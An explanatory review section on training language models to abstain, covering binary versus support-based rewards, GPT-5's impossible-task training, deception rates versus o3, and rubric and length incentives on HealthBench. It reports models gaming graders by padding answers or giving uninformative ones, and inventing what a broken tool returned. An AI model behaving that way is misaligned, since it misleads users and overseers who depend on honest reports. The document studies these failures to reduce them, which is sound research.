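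| GPQA | 48.8% → 44.2% | 50.0% → 28.3% | 1.2% → 27.5% | 49.4% → 60.9% |

On PopQA, the share of questions the model declined rose by 46.8 percentage points. Wrong answers fell by 44.4 points and right ones by only 2.4, so the model chose well when to decline. If it had declined at random, more than a fifth of the answers it gave up would have been right. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had not forgotten the facts.

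The model still answered too often. More than half of its PopQA answers were wrong, so with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would have scored higher by declining every question.

#### Vague and padded answers

For longer texts, Chen and colleagues compared their reward with VeriScore, which measures the share of claims that the evidence supports. As with PARENT's precision, an extra claim tends to raise this score when it is more likely to be supported than the existing claims. A model can therefore score higher by adding safe but irrelevant facts or by replacing details with generalities, and the VeriScore-trained model did both. Its win rate in AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares responses for overall quality, fell from 54.7% to 42.2%. With the binary reward, the win rate was 53.9%.

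The binary reward also shortened biographies from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. This reward strongly favors brevity because one error forfeits all of it. If a biography has 30 claims and each is independently 95% likely to be right, there is only a 21% chance that all are right. In one experiment with β = 0.001, the model exploited this by giving very short, uninformative responses, and tripling β prevented it. The researchers also stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

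The experiment shows that a grader with evidence the model lacks can teach the model to abstain, but these comparisons don't isolate the effect of penalising contradictions instead of rewarding support. When Chen and colleagues rewarded the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict, the model again padded its answers with true but less relevant statements. They conclude that judging the response as a whole matters too.

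### Removing the image or breaking the tool

If a developer deletes the image from a question about it, the model should abstain regardless of what it knows, because it cannot honestly describe an image it was not given.

OpenAI used this approach to train GPT-5's reasoning version. The GPT-5 system card describes three kinds of impossible task. Some were coding tasks that lacked something essential, such as network access. In other tasks, tools such as a web browser were switched off or returned error codes. In the third kind, the user's request was missing important content. The model earned reward for admitting that it could not complete the task. The card also acknowledges that reinforcement learning can teach models to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, since successful attempts earn a high reward.

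The tests compared GPT-5 with the earlier o3. OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, for example by inventing what a broken browser found:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses, broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive responses, coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Unanswerable questions declined, AbstentionBench | 44% | 53% |
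| Wrong answers, SimpleQA without web access | 46% | 40% |

The missing-image test described earlier showed a similar fall. Improvements were largest on tests that resembled the training tasks. They were much smaller on AbstentionBench, which includes vague questions and false premises, and on SimpleQA, where the question is complete but the model never learned the answer. This fits Ahmed and colleagues' finding that learning to notice one kind of missing evidence only partly carries over to others. The comparison between GPT-5 and o3 isn't a controlled experiment, though, because the models differ in many other ways.

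### Rubrics written from a better-informed answer

Many requests have no single right answer, so developers also grade with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that each add or subtract points. A quick way to write a rubric is to turn the contents of a good answer into criteria. If the person who wrote that answer knew more than the prompt contains, the rubric will require facts the model can't have.

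Suppose someone writes that their mother has started new blood pressure tablets and feels dizzy. A doctor who has seen the mother's records replies that amlodipine is the likely cause, and the rubric gives 5 points for naming amlodipine. The model doesn't know which tablets she takes. If it has a 20% chance of guessing the drug, guessing averages 1 point on this criterion, while asking which tablets she takes scores 0. If the rubric also deducted 3 points for naming the wrong drug, the same guess would average −1.4 points, and guessing would outscore asking only when the model's chance of being right was above 3/8.

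The rubric's author could also check each criterion against the prompt, as ToTTo's annotators checked each phrase against the table, and replace the criterion about amlodipine with one that rewards asking about the tablets. A grader that only looked for contradictions could still use the doctor's records.

OpenAI's results on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric, show a related incentive to write longer answers. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that longer answers have more chances to meet criteria that earn points. OpenAI now deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Before this adjustment, GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 with answers averaging 4,222 characters, and GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 with answers averaging 2,313. After it, GPT-5.5 led by 56.5 to 50.9. The extra text may be true and useful advice, so these results are evidence that rubrics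 can reward longer answers, but only indirect evidence that they reward fabrication.

A high overall score can also hide a model's failure to ask for missing information. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 asked for context much less often than GPT-5.2 on HealthBench's Consensus criteria, and did worse at asking for it when information might be missing. GPT-5.4 still scored higher overall on those criteria, at 96.6% compared with 94.5%.
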